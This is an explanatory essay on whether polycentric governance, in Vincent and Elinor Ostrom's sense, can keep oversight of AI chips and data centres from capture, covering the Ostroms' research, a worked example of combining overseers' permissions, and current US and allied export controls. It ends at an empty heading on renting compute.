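# Polycentric governance of AI compute: can many partial overseers resist capture?

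## What is polycentric governance, and what would it mean for AI compute?

In polycentric governance, several formally independent authorities with overlapping powers adjust to one another under shared rules. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists at Indiana University, developed the theory from the 1960s. They began with American cities, where many councils, police forces and special districts govern the same area, and later studied shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments, companies and civil-society groups each hold part of the power to oversee it. Dividing that power might protect oversight from anyone who wants to use it for their own ends. It might also let firms and states pick the laxest overseer, leave gaps in oversight, or give so many bodies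 a say that nothing gets done.

### Why compute is open to oversight

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and whoever has a copy can pass it on. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built their case for governing AI through its hardware on that difference. (Five of the nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, which is worth noting where the subject is who steers oversight.)

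They identify four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in one cluster, which draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to ship a chip and a data centre can turn a customer away, whereas keeping people from a dataset or a trained model is much harder. It is quantifiable, because an operator can count chips and operations, report the figures and let someone else verify them. This makes it workable to set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or chip performance above which a legal duty applies. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns.

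Overseeing compute suits the largest AI projects but works poorly for smaller ones. Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale compute alone, and they concede that better algorithms, better hardware and narrow but dangerous models that need few chips all weaken the approach.

Concentration also has a drawback. It makes compute easy to control because a few firms in a few countries can decide who else gets it, and this helps anyone trying to capture oversight as much as anyone trying to make it work. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute. Anyone who wants many independent overseers therefore has to establish them in a supply chain with very few centres of control.

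### What the Ostroms meant

The Ostroms took the word "polycentric" from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who contrasted two ways of organising a social task in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). In a directed order, a superior commands subordinates, while in a polycentric order, many people or bodies act independently and adjust to one another within general rules. Polanyi's examples of polycentric order were markets and the courts, but he did not think government itself could work this way.

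Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren thought the many separate governments of an American metropolis could function as a system. They were responding to reformers who, in 1961, called this arrangement organised chaos and wanted to merge the governments. In an essay reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (Ostrom 1991), they used "polycentric" for an arrangement in which many bodies make decisions and none is formally subordinate to another. It is a question of fact, to settle case by case, if these centres also form a system. They do if they take each other into account when they compete, sign contracts and cooperate, and have somewhere to take their conflicts.

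Eleven years later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the earlier essay had "seriously neglected" one of Polanyi's elements, the general system of rules. The full definition therefore has three parts: independent centres, mutual adjustment among them, and rules that bind them all. Aligica and Tarko, in their own *Polycentricity*, similarly describe many decision centres with limited and autonomous prerogatives under an overarching set of rules.

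The parts of polycentric governance apply to AI compute roughly as follows. An overseer is independent if no other overseer can dismiss its head, cut its budget or take back its mandate. A data-centre inspectorate that answers to the export-control minister is not independent, even if it has its own name. Mutual adjustment happens when an auditor accepts another overseer's inspection report, or tightens its own checks after learning that another overseer has relaxed theirs. The rules set which overseer is responsible for which chips, what evidence the overseers must share and who decides when they disagree.

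The rules look like the hard part of applying Ostrom's theory to compute. In the theory, a constitution supplies the rules, and legislatures, courts and officials with separate powers enforce them on one another. But several of the overseers of compute are sovereign states. Ostrom adopted Alexander Hamilton's view that a body unable to enforce its own resolutions is not a government, and placed the United Nations in that category. Two governments that quarrel over a shipment of chips can use treaties and bargaining, but no court has the kind of authority over both that an American court has over a city and a county. One of the main uncertainties in applying the theory is how far agreements, technical standards and habit can substitute for a constitution.

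Ostrom argued that how well a polycentric system performs depends on three conditions: the size of each unit matches the reach of the problem it handles, the units cooperate where they would all gain, and they have some way to resolve disputes. The first condition matters a good deal for compute because compute problems vary so much in size. A data centre's strain on the local grid concerns a region, chip smuggling crosses borders, and a dangerous model could harm people far from the machines that trained it.

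The Ostroms proposed handling problems of different sizes by nesting smaller governing bodies within larger ones, with each body dealing with problems at its own scale. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, quote Elinor Ostrom's description of systems in which some units are general-purpose governments and others are highly specialised, including private associations. Her field studies of shared resources led her to think local self-government seldom lasts without such a surrounding structure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI, including shared pools of compute, with each enclosing layer supplying the governance functions that the layer inside it lacks. It also identifies compute as the most contested place to give users a collective say, so this is more a design proposal than a description of existing practice.

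That list deliberately includes private associations. Vincent Ostrom said in an interview in *Rethinking Institutional Analysis* (Aligica, 2003) that governance need not come from states alone. *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) likewise counts corporations, professional associations and voluntary groups as possible centres of authority, so long as somebody in them makes collective decisions for a definable group. An industry body that certifies data centres would qualify. A campaign group with no right to inspect or decide anything would not, though it can influence the overseers.

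### Fragmentation, federalism and scattered chips

Vincent Ostrom often used "fragmentation of authority" as a neutral phrase for having many governments in one place. "Fragmentation" is more useful in a narrower sense, for many authorities over one subject without the shared rules or mutual adjustment that would make them a system. For Blomquist and Schröder, an analyst looking at any structure of many organisations has to ask whether it is a polycentric arrangement or a "fragmented and uncoordinated, polycentric mess", and real cases lie somewhere between.

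How well multiple overseers work depends on how they coordinate as well as how many there are. Suppose two regulators inspect the same data centre. The second can catch what the first missed if it reads the first's report and looks where the first did not, but if each assumes that the other has counted the chips, nobody counts them. McGinnis points out that even in a well-coordinated system, citizens may find it hard to tell which official to blame for a bad result because so many bodies are involved.

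Federalism is closely related to polycentric governance. In 1964, the political scientist William Riker defined a constitution as federal if two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level is autonomous in at least one area of action, and something guarantees that autonomy. Ostrom found this definition too thin and broadened it to cover many overlapping units, which brings it close to polycentricity. Under Riker's narrower definition, federalism is one kind of polycentric order, limited to levels of government within one country. Compute oversight does not fit that definition, because an export office in one country and a certification body in another can both have power over a data centre in a third, with no federation joining them.

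Polycentric oversight also differs from spreading chips among many owners. A thousand small data centres with different owners could all answer to one regulator, while one enormous data centre could answer to several independent bodies. People may want wide ownership for its own sake, and Sastry and colleagues include redistributing AI development within and across countries among the things compute policy could attempt. But wide ownership does not add a check on how the chips are used, and it may remove one, since compute is detectable because it is concentrated in large clusters.

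### Capture

Capture is the steering of an overseer to serve a private, official or national interest instead of its stated purpose. It takes three forms.

An industry can capture its regulator. A chip firm or an AI developer may win lenient treatment by hiring the regulator's staff, supplying the only experts in the field or paying for the audits. Capture can also produce strict rules, because an established developer may prefer rules that a smaller rival cannot afford to meet.

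Officials can also capture the body they run. The people in charge of a chip registry might use it to watch political opponents, favour a friend's company or protect their own budget. McGinnis describes the general danger as governance that amounts to "mere domination", in which power-holders make rules for others and exempt themselves. Vincent Ostrom treated the same danger as a limit on the whole theory, arguing in 1972 that a metropolitan area can govern itself polycentrically only as long as no single set of decision makers dominates all the decision-making structures.

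A state can also capture shared oversight by turning it against other states. It might hold back a competitor's AI industry in the name of safety, or use inspections to collect commercial secrets. An export office that exists to keep advanced chips from a rival is not captured when it refuses a licence, because that is its stated purpose. But a government that steers an international safety inspectorate to the same end has captured it. Much of the existing leverage over compute serves openly national purposes, so a safety regime that relies on it starts out closer to this form of capture than its designers might like.

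### Four powers, and two ways to combine them

An overseer of compute can hold any of four powers. It can see what is happening by inspecting sites, receiving reports or tracking chips. It can permit or refuse a sale or a training run beforehand. It can stop an activity already under way. It can punish afterwards, with a fine, a ban or the public loss of a certificate. Sastry and colleagues divide the subject by what governance achieves, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Dividing it by power is more useful when several bodies share the work, because it shows what each body can do. For example, an agency that can order a shutdown but relies on another body's inspectors for its information is no more independent than those inspectors.

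Take an invented data centre, Harrow Point, with 50,000 AI chips. It answers to three overseers.

| Overseer | See | Permit | Stop | Punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National safety agency | Inspects the site and its records | Approves large training runs | Orders a shutdown | Fines the operator |
| Foreign export office, which licensed the chips | Checks where the chips are | Approves large training runs, as a condition of the licence | Has no such power | Refuses future licences |
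| Independent audit body | Reads summaries of what the chips are doing | Certifies large training runs | Has no such power | Withdraws its certificate in public |

A developer wants to rent the whole site for a three-month training run, and all three overseers have some power to permit it. Whether the run can go ahead depends on how their permissions combine. The developer needs permission from only one of them under alternative authority, but from all three under cumulative authority.

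Suppose the run is dangerous, an honest overseer would refuse it, and the developer has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each overseer, independently of the others. A single overseer would wrongly approve the run 10% of the time. With three overseers and alternative authority, the figure rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³), because the developer needs to capture only one of them. With cumulative authority, it falls to 0.1% (0.1³), because the developer must capture all three.

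Now suppose the run is harmless and a rival company wants to block it, with the same one-in-ten chance of capturing each overseer. The results swap. The rival succeeds about 27% of the time under cumulative authority, because one overseer's refusal is enough to block the run. Under alternative authority it has to capture all three, which happens 0.1% of the time. With a quorum, where any two of the three overseers can approve a run, the chance of successful capture is 2.8% in both this case and the previous one.

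Those figures assume that each overseer is captured independently. If one company pays for all three, or one government can pressure them all, they may be captured together. In the extreme case, where they are always captured together, the chance of capture goes back to 10% under every rule, and the extra overseers add paperwork but no protection.

The same distinction applies to the other powers. If any one overseer could stop the run, their authority would be cumulative for the developer, who would have to satisfy all three. The power to punish is cumulative if a settlement with one overseer doesn't close the case for the others. The power to see is cumulative if the operator must report to every overseer rather than choosing among them.

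Vincent Ostrom described both arrangements and called both polycentric. In his account of city services, he stresses what the 1991 book calls "competitive option", with several providers in place of one monopoly, which is close to alternative authority. In his account of constitutions, each branch of government stays independent because it can veto the others' actions, which is cumulative authority. So advice to make compute oversight polycentric leaves open the most important choice, which of the two arrangements to use. Harrow Point's designers could even choose differently for each power. For example, they could require all three approvals before a run starts but let the operator file one set of records that every overseer can read.

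## What did the Ostroms find, and does it carry over to chips?

The Ostroms and their colleagues tested their theory on police departments, groundwater basins, fisheries and irrigation systems. They found that many small authorities often governed as well as one large one, and sometimes better. But they studied public services and natural resources, so whether the results apply to compute depends on why those arrangements worked.

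### Small police departments

Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge the many police departments of American metropolitan areas because they thought a large department could do more for the same money. Elinor Ostrom's team tested this by comparing neighbourhoods with similar housing density, income, racial make-up and home ownership but police departments of different sizes. They surveyed residents about the service they got, estimated what the police spent on each neighbourhood, and used both to judge efficiency.

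They did this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The St. Louis study used 1972 data covering 29 police agencies and 44 neighbourhoods. No large, centralised department outperformed smaller ones across several measures in any of these cities. Where residents' answers differed, the small departments tended to do better.

The starkest comparison was in Chicago. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared the city's police department with two neighbourhood-sized ones, all serving Black residents. Shareable's *What Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom’s early work tells us about defunding the police* reports that people in the small cities got service as good as Chicago's or better, although Chicago spent far more. The team also examined a 1966 survey of 2,000 residents in 109 cities. Larger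 cities spent more on police, but residents did not rate the service more highly where spending was higher.

A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that areas with many separate departments on patrol got more output from the same inputs, as did areas where only a few organisations ran the radio communications and crime laboratories. The efficient arrangement was many patrol forces sharing a few technical services. Compute oversight could copy it, with several inspectorates using one laboratory to examine suspect chips. But whoever controlled the laboratory would have influence over every inspectorate that relied on it.

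In the same 80 areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. The researchers were therefore comparing small departments with large ones, not studying several authorities that watch the same target. Harrow Point's three overseers would all watch one operator, a situation the police studies hardly cover.

The explanation for the small departments' success also fits compute poorly. Elinor Ostrom identified three mechanisms from her early work on cities: small and medium-sized cities monitored performance and costs more closely, unhappy residents could move to another town, and a small town could hire a larger producer and switch if the service was poor. The last two depend on the people being served having a way to leave. With compute, the developer can leave most easily, by moving its training run to a more lenient country, while the people the model might harm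 can't move away from it. The ability to leave, which kept police departments responsive to residents, could therefore make compute overseers responsive to the firms they oversee.

Community policing built on the police findings, but *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) cites later research suggesting that it was generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable once widely adopted. The paper attributes these failures to strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. This suggests that a local body may not keep working the same way once larger governments take an interest in it, though it doesn't overturn the original comparisons.

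### Groundwater, fisheries and a laboratory game

Elinor Ostrom's 1965 study of a coastal groundwater basin in southern California is a closer match for compute. The basin's users, including private water companies, city utilities and oil companies, were pumping out water faster than it naturally refilled. Seawater was seeping in and threatened to ruin the supply. Each user gained from its own pumping but shared the damage with all the others.

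The parties met monthly in a private water association, faced each other in court, and went to the legislature and then to the voters to set up a special district to replenish the basin. Elinor Ostrom and other researchers studied water supply across California in the 1960s and found substantial evidence that public and private agencies could organise it productively without one authority in charge.

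Like AI developers, these were large organisations with competing interests. But they had two advantages that AI developers lack. They all stood to lose their own water if the basin failed, and they all answered to the same courts and legislature, unlike developers in rival countries.

Her team then screened more than 500 case studies to look for patterns, and coded those with enough detail, which covered 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Over 70% of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. Ostrom reported 40% for the 12 government-run systems, but the count she printed beside it, seven, would make it 58%. The farmer-run systems did better on either figure, but the gap is much smaller if 58% is right, and 12 systems is a small sample to generalise from.

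All the self-organised groups had rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take, monitored one another, and punished cheats. None of them used the "grim trigger" strategy common in theoretical models, where a single breach ends cooperation for good.

To isolate what made the difference, Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker ran a laboratory game. Eight people each received tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource. A player who put *x* of their *e* tokens into the shared resource earned

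*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*)

where *w* is the safe return per token, *X* is the total that all the players put into the shared resource, and *F*(*X*) is what the resource yields. Each player's share of the yield matches their share of the tokens, so putting in one more token takes some of the yield away from everyone else. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource. Game theory predicted 64, or eight each, because no player could then gain by changing their own choice. The players, who could not talk, put in even more than that.

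In laboratory experiments, players who could talk overused the resource less and earned more, even though nothing bound them to keep their promises. This is encouraging for AI developers, who know who their rivals are and can talk to them. But the stakes for developers would be far larger, and the experiments provide little evidence of how long unenforced promises would last under those conditions.

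### What would the shared resource be?

The Ostroms defined a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people out of and in which what one person takes is no longer there for others. Fisheries and groundwater meet both conditions, but compute meets only the second. A chip that is busy with one developer's training run can't do another's, but its owner can easily keep people off it, so chips are private goods in the Ostroms' classification.

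*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, counts compute as one of five layers of AI that can be held in common, alongside data, models, knowledge and energy. Its examples are the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC programme, which pool publicly funded computing for broad access. On this account, a resource is a commons if a community holds the decision rights over it. How easily others can be kept out varies, and frontier compute is at the highly rival end of the range.

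The two positions are compatible. Elinor Ostrom distinguished the nature of a resource from the way people own it, and a group can decide to share something that it could have divided up. A university consortium that pools its chips has to decide who gets time on them and stop members from taking more than their share. Even if its members solve this governance problem very well, that would do nothing to check a developer that has 50,000 chips of its own and no reason to join.

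Private ownership still leaves some room for other bodies. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom divided property in a resource into five rights: to enter it, to take from it, to manage it, to exclude others, and to sell or lease those rights. Different people can hold different rights. A cloud customer has the right to use chips for a while, the data-centre operator manages them, and a government may have a say in whether their owner can resell them abroad. Compute oversight mostly works by taking one of these rights out of the owner's sole control. An overseer that can veto resales or approve training runs may have no say over the other rights.

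If the chips themselves are not the commons, the best candidate is what oversight is supposed to produce, such as safety from dangerous AI. Like peace, this safety is a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety does not reduce another's. The usual problem with public goods is that everyone waits for somebody else to provide them, while Ostrom's fishers had to prevent overuse.

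Developers' trust that their rivals are complying looks more like a fishery. A developer is more likely to delay a training run for safety tests if it believes its competitors are doing the same. All developers benefit from this trust, but each can gain by secretly cheating, which depletes it. The analogy is loose because nobody can measure trust the way they can measure fish. Still, trust is what many compute overseers would be protecting, and the need to protect it explains why competitors might accept inspections they would otherwise resist.

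### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom expected to find particular rules that successful groups shared in the coded cases. Instead she found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, and no set of rules worked everywhere. So she looked for broader features that long-lasting systems had and failed ones lacked. She called these design principles, though she later thought "best practices" might have been clearer.

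In 2009, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás checked the principles against more than 100 studies, and two-thirds of the studies supported them. Ostrom adopted their revised wording, which the table below uses.

| Principle | What it asks for | Fit to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Good for large clusters, weaker for rented and scattered chips |
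| 2. Local fit | Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Poor, since outsiders bear much of the risk |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected can help change the rules | Poor, since few of the people at risk have a say |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors who are users, or answer to users, watch both the users and the resource | Good for counting chips, doubtful on whom the monitors answer to |
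| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with repeated breaches | Good for late or faulty reports, bad for a catastrophic first breach |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | Fair within a country, weak between countries |
| 7. Right to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | Mixed, since competition law may restrict deals between rival developers |
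| 8. Nesting | Smaller bodies work within larger ones | Plausible within a country, but the top layer is missing between countries |

Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries carries over best, because chips are easy to count and to withhold. But a registry of chip owners would not show who is currently renting the chips, and it is the renter who trains models on them.

Monitoring involves watching both the users of a resource and the condition of the resource, and compute is well suited only to the first. Inspectors can watch users by counting chips and checking records. The pumpers in California could check the condition of their resource by measuring how far the water level had fallen, so they knew whether their limits were strict enough. Compute overseers have no comparable measure of safety. They could confirm that every developer had stayed below a compute threshold without knowing whether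 the threshold was right, particularly if better algorithms had made the same amount of computation more dangerous.

Graduated sanctions raise a different problem. A fisher who takes too much once does limited damage, so a small penalty and a chance to return to good standing make sense. The same goes for a data centre that files its report a week late. But if a single forbidden training run could produce a model that does irreversible harm, the overseers can't wait for a second offence. They would need the power to refuse or stop the run, and would keep graduated penalties for lesser breaches.

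### Who should the monitors answer to?

The monitors Elinor Ostrom described were either users or accountable to users. This works in a fishery because the fishers who can hold a monitor to account catch less when that monitor lets someone overfish. Seeing honest monitoring also gives each fisher a reason to follow the rules.

AI developers use the compute, but most of the people their models could harm are outside the industry. Suppose five developers who rent space at Harrow Point set up an inspectorate, share its costs and can replace its director by majority vote. If one of them secretly does a larger training run than it reported, the other four want to know, so the inspectorate has good reason to be strict. But if all five want to skip an expensive safety test, nobody with power over the director wants the test enforced, and the inspectorate is captured by its own members.

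So an industry's monitors may be reliable when a breach hurts other firms, but not when it hurts outsiders. This makes them better suited to checking the accuracy of developers' reports than to deciding what developers are allowed to do. Fishers can also collude against outsiders, but in Ostrom's cases a group that agreed to ignore its own limits would soon have damaged its own livelihood.

The answer also depends on what the shared resource is. In the pooled compute described in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, researchers lose machine time when someone takes too much, so they are the right people to hold the monitors to account. If the shared resource is safety, its users are the general public, and under Ostrom's principle the monitors should answer to them. If it is trust among competitors, the developers have a legitimate claim to some control as well. The principle does not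 specify how to divide that control, but it does not support giving the developers all of it.

### Where polycentric systems go wrong

In a 2010 paper, Elinor Ostrom applied polycentric governance to climate change, a problem that, like AI, no single government can solve. Morrison, Adger and colleagues, in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, date a dramatic rise in research on the subject to that paper. The results were less clear than the popularity of the research might suggest.

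*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020, most often about water and climate. McGinnis, a former director of the Ostroms' research centre, was a co-author, so this was not a hostile review. It then focused on the 112 articles that examined how polycentric governance worked. Only about half of those assessed its performance, and just 33 stated a hypothesis or proposition. Many articles found that polycentric governance helped people manage resources or adapt to change, often provided that the authorities had good ways to coordinate. Others found it ineffective or harmful.

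Most of the studies in the full sample covered two years or less, which is a serious limitation because capture may take much longer to develop. An inspectorate could perform well for its first two years, while it still had its original staff and the public's attention, and then gradually come to depend on the firms it inspected. The review also searched for the term "polycentric governance", so it would have missed relevant studies that used other words. Even so, it gives little reason to think that researchers have established when dividing authority works.

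In *Governing Complexity*, Carlisle (2018) tried to specify what a polycentric system needs to work well, in a model also published with the environmental social scientist Rebecca Gruby. Under the model, the system's authorities should try different approaches and have ways to learn from each other. Common rules should bind them, and they should be accountable and able to resolve disputes. They should also operate at several levels, and the reach of each should match the problem it deals with.

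Carlisle then applied the model to a fishery in the Northern Reef of Palau, a Pacific island nation. The system did not fully deliver the benefits scholars expect from polycentric governance, partly because of gaps in these supporting conditions.

Accountability is a particular weakness of polycentric systems. Carlisle describes Evan Lieberman's research on infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same responsibilities. Citizens could not tell whom to blame, and each body had an incentive to leave the work to the others. But Carlisle also cites the argument that overlapping bodies are harder for one interest to capture. The same system could have overseers that are hard to capture and also do very little.

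Formal independence may not help much either. Carlisle notes that a central government can hand responsibilities to local bodies and still control them through funding and reporting requirements. A powerful member can also dominate the forums where authorities coordinate, and shape what the others know. For example, three compute overseers might each resist pressure from a developer but still rely on a joint technical committee whose experts all come from that developer.

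McGinnis lists six ways in which real systems fall short of the polycentric ideal. In compute oversight they might look like this:

- Structural inequities: large developers and rich governments can send experts to every meeting, while small states and civil-society groups can't.
- Incremental bias: overseers agree on small adjustments to a threshold when a new training method has made the whole threshold useless.
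- High complexity: the rules are so intricate that only firms with large legal departments can find their way through them.
- Structural fissures: rival blocs of countries build separate systems and stop accepting each other's inspections.
- Coordination failures: overseers collect chip counts in incompatible formats, so nobody can add them up.
- Lack of normative clarity: one overseer is there to prevent accidents, another to keep a national lead and a third to widen access, and they can't agree on what counts as success.

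Baldwin and colleagues list two related dangers: powerful actors can manipulate the system for private gain, and too many veto points can prevent any response. McGinnis still favours polycentric governance because even a flawed system leaves people with several ways to improve it. This hope is reasonable, but Baldwin and colleagues found no study that directly tested whether a long series of successful adjustments gives people more options for solving later problems.

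Morrison and colleagues are more worried about power, which they think researchers on polycentric governance have neglected. They distinguish three kinds. Power by design comes from laws and formal rules, pragmatic power belongs to the people who apply those rules, and framing power is the ability to shape how others see an issue. In one of their cases, national and state laws and a World Heritage listing all protect Australia's Great Barrier Reef, but officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying some of the rules. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media also presented regulation as an obstacle to economic development, which built public support for repealing related laws.

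This happened without anyone taking over any of the reef's authorities. An AI developer could do much the same by befriending the inspectors who decide which discrepancies to pursue, and by persuading the public that inspections will give a foreign rival the lead. Morrison and colleagues add that having many institutions can both allow this kind of manipulation and hide it. Counting a data centre's overseers and checking that each is legally independent would not reveal it.

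They suggest that highly decentralised arrangements may suit established problems where people agree on the solution and have roughly equal power, such as water pollution from a known source. New problems, with less agreement and very unequal power, may need a polycentric system with a stronger central authority. They offer this as a question for research. Compute oversight clearly belongs in the second group. If they are right, it would need more central authority than most of the Ostroms' cases had, and that authority would itself be worth capturing.

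## Who holds a check on AI compute today?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already a strong central authority over one part of the compute supply chain, because it licenses exports of advanced chips, including many that never enter the United States. Most other overseers can observe or punish some activity but can't prevent much.

### Design, tools and fabrication

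A few American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the chips used for frontier AI. They don't need government approval for their designs, but they have some control over what happens to the finished chips because they choose their customers and write the software the chips depend on. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

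Governments can intervene at this stage through chip-design software. In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers, most of them American, to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction in early July, during trade talks. An overseer that can impose and withdraw controls by letter can act quickly, but much of what it does depends on who instructs it.

The most advanced chips also require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government decides where ASML may export them and has never allowed one to go to China. Japan licenses exports of other essential equipment, including some of Tokyo Electron's machines for processing silicon wafers. Both governments tightened their controls in 2023, after American pressure.

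TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most leading AI processors, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Both countries require licenses for sensitive exports. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list of buyers that need a permit.

Fabricators also do some overseeing for the US government. BIS requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has now narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption for designers it has not approved or authorised. A company in Taiwan may therefore have to vet its customers under American rules without any Taiwanese official taking part.

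### How American law reaches chips made abroad

Export controls usually apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. The US foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

BIS's regulations contain several versions of the rule, including ones for Russia, Iran and Chinese supercomputers. The advanced computing version has a product test and a destination test, and a chip must meet both.

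To meet the product test, a chip must fall into one of the listed categories and have one of two links to American technology. The chip can be the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is already under US export rules, such as certain design software. Or it can come from a foreign plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it such as an important machine, is itself a direct product of listed American technology.

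The destination test asks whether the shipper knows where the chip is going, and any location worldwide counts. This test therefore excludes almost nothing.

A chip that meets both tests is subject to American export rules, but the shipper doesn't always need a licence. Other parts of the regulations set out which destinations, buyers and uses require one. The US can therefore add a country to the licensing list without claiming new power over foreign-made chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier plan for worldwide licensing.

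Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan, in a factory that uses an inspection machine built in Malaysia from listed American technology. The company sells 1,000 of the chips to a data centre in Shanghai. Neither the buyer nor the seller is in the United States, and the chips never pass through it. But the machine's use brings the chips under American rules, and the sale needs an American licence because China is a restricted destination.

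If the company ships the chips anyway, BIS can't send police to Singapore, but it can seek penalties or put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods and technology. The threat works because few companies in this part of the chip industry can do without American tools and software. If foreign suppliers developed substitutes, the rule would lose much of its force.

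A related rule covers chipmaking equipment, and for some machines the link to American technology can be even more indirect. A foreign machine can fall under the rule because it contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant that is itself a product of American technology. BIS exempts exports of this equipment from certain countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which run their own controls. Their licensing offices are formally independent, but they have the final say over many of these machines only as long as Washington keeps the exemption.

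### Who oversees the export office?

BIS isn't independent of the rest of the US government. BIS (2026) described its own November rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A president who wants to trade a chip control for a concession on something else faces little resistance from inside BIS.

One such concession may be the affiliates rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half-owned by them. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to the notice, the law allows such changes without prior public comment.

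Congress is the strongest independent check on BIS. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move in July to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that his approval was the last one needed to attach the bills. They had not become law by 5 December.

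- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for partner countries to align their own controls.

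The 30-day window would add a second check on some exports, since an exporter would need BIS to approve the sale and Congress not to block it. The MATCH Act would weaken independent checks abroad by giving the Dutch and Japanese governments less room to differ from Washington.

The Chip Security Act could let BIS see more, but how much more depends on choices the bill leaves to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism, with "periodic" audits as only one of the options. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

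The argument over whether tracking is feasible also shows how much overseers depend on the industry for technical advice. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If his account is right, lawmakers who relied on the association got a more pessimistic assessment than its most important member gave in private.

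### Import rules, sites and electricity

A chip with an American export licence may still be blocked by the buyer's country. In late 2025, according to press reports, China told data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips. The US government still considers sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the generation before Blackwell, case by case. Some of these sales therefore need the consent of two rival governments, an unplanned form of cumulative authority. The US wants to limit China's computing power and China wants to end its dependence on American suppliers, so a refusal from either is weak evidence of whether the buyer would use the chips safely.

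Countries along the route can add their own controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship high-performance AI chips of American origin. The requirement gives its trade ministry a chance to see a shipment that BIS might miss.

Data centres also need approval from planning authorities and a grid connection from electricity companies. These bodies rarely appear in discussions of AI oversight, but their decisions matter a great deal to data-centre owners. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay to an American site cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity cost less, at $441 million.

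They estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They stress that these figures are uncertain, and the Emirati figure excludes possible delays from war in the region. Still, judging by their model, a local authority that can delay a project for a year seems to have more financial leverage than many AI regulators.

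But these bodies look at noise, water use and the load on the grid. A planning board can turn down a data centre because its cooling fans are too loud, but it usually has no authority to ask what the chips will train. Giving it that authority would add an overseer that can block a data centre but has very little expertise in AI training.

### Renting compute

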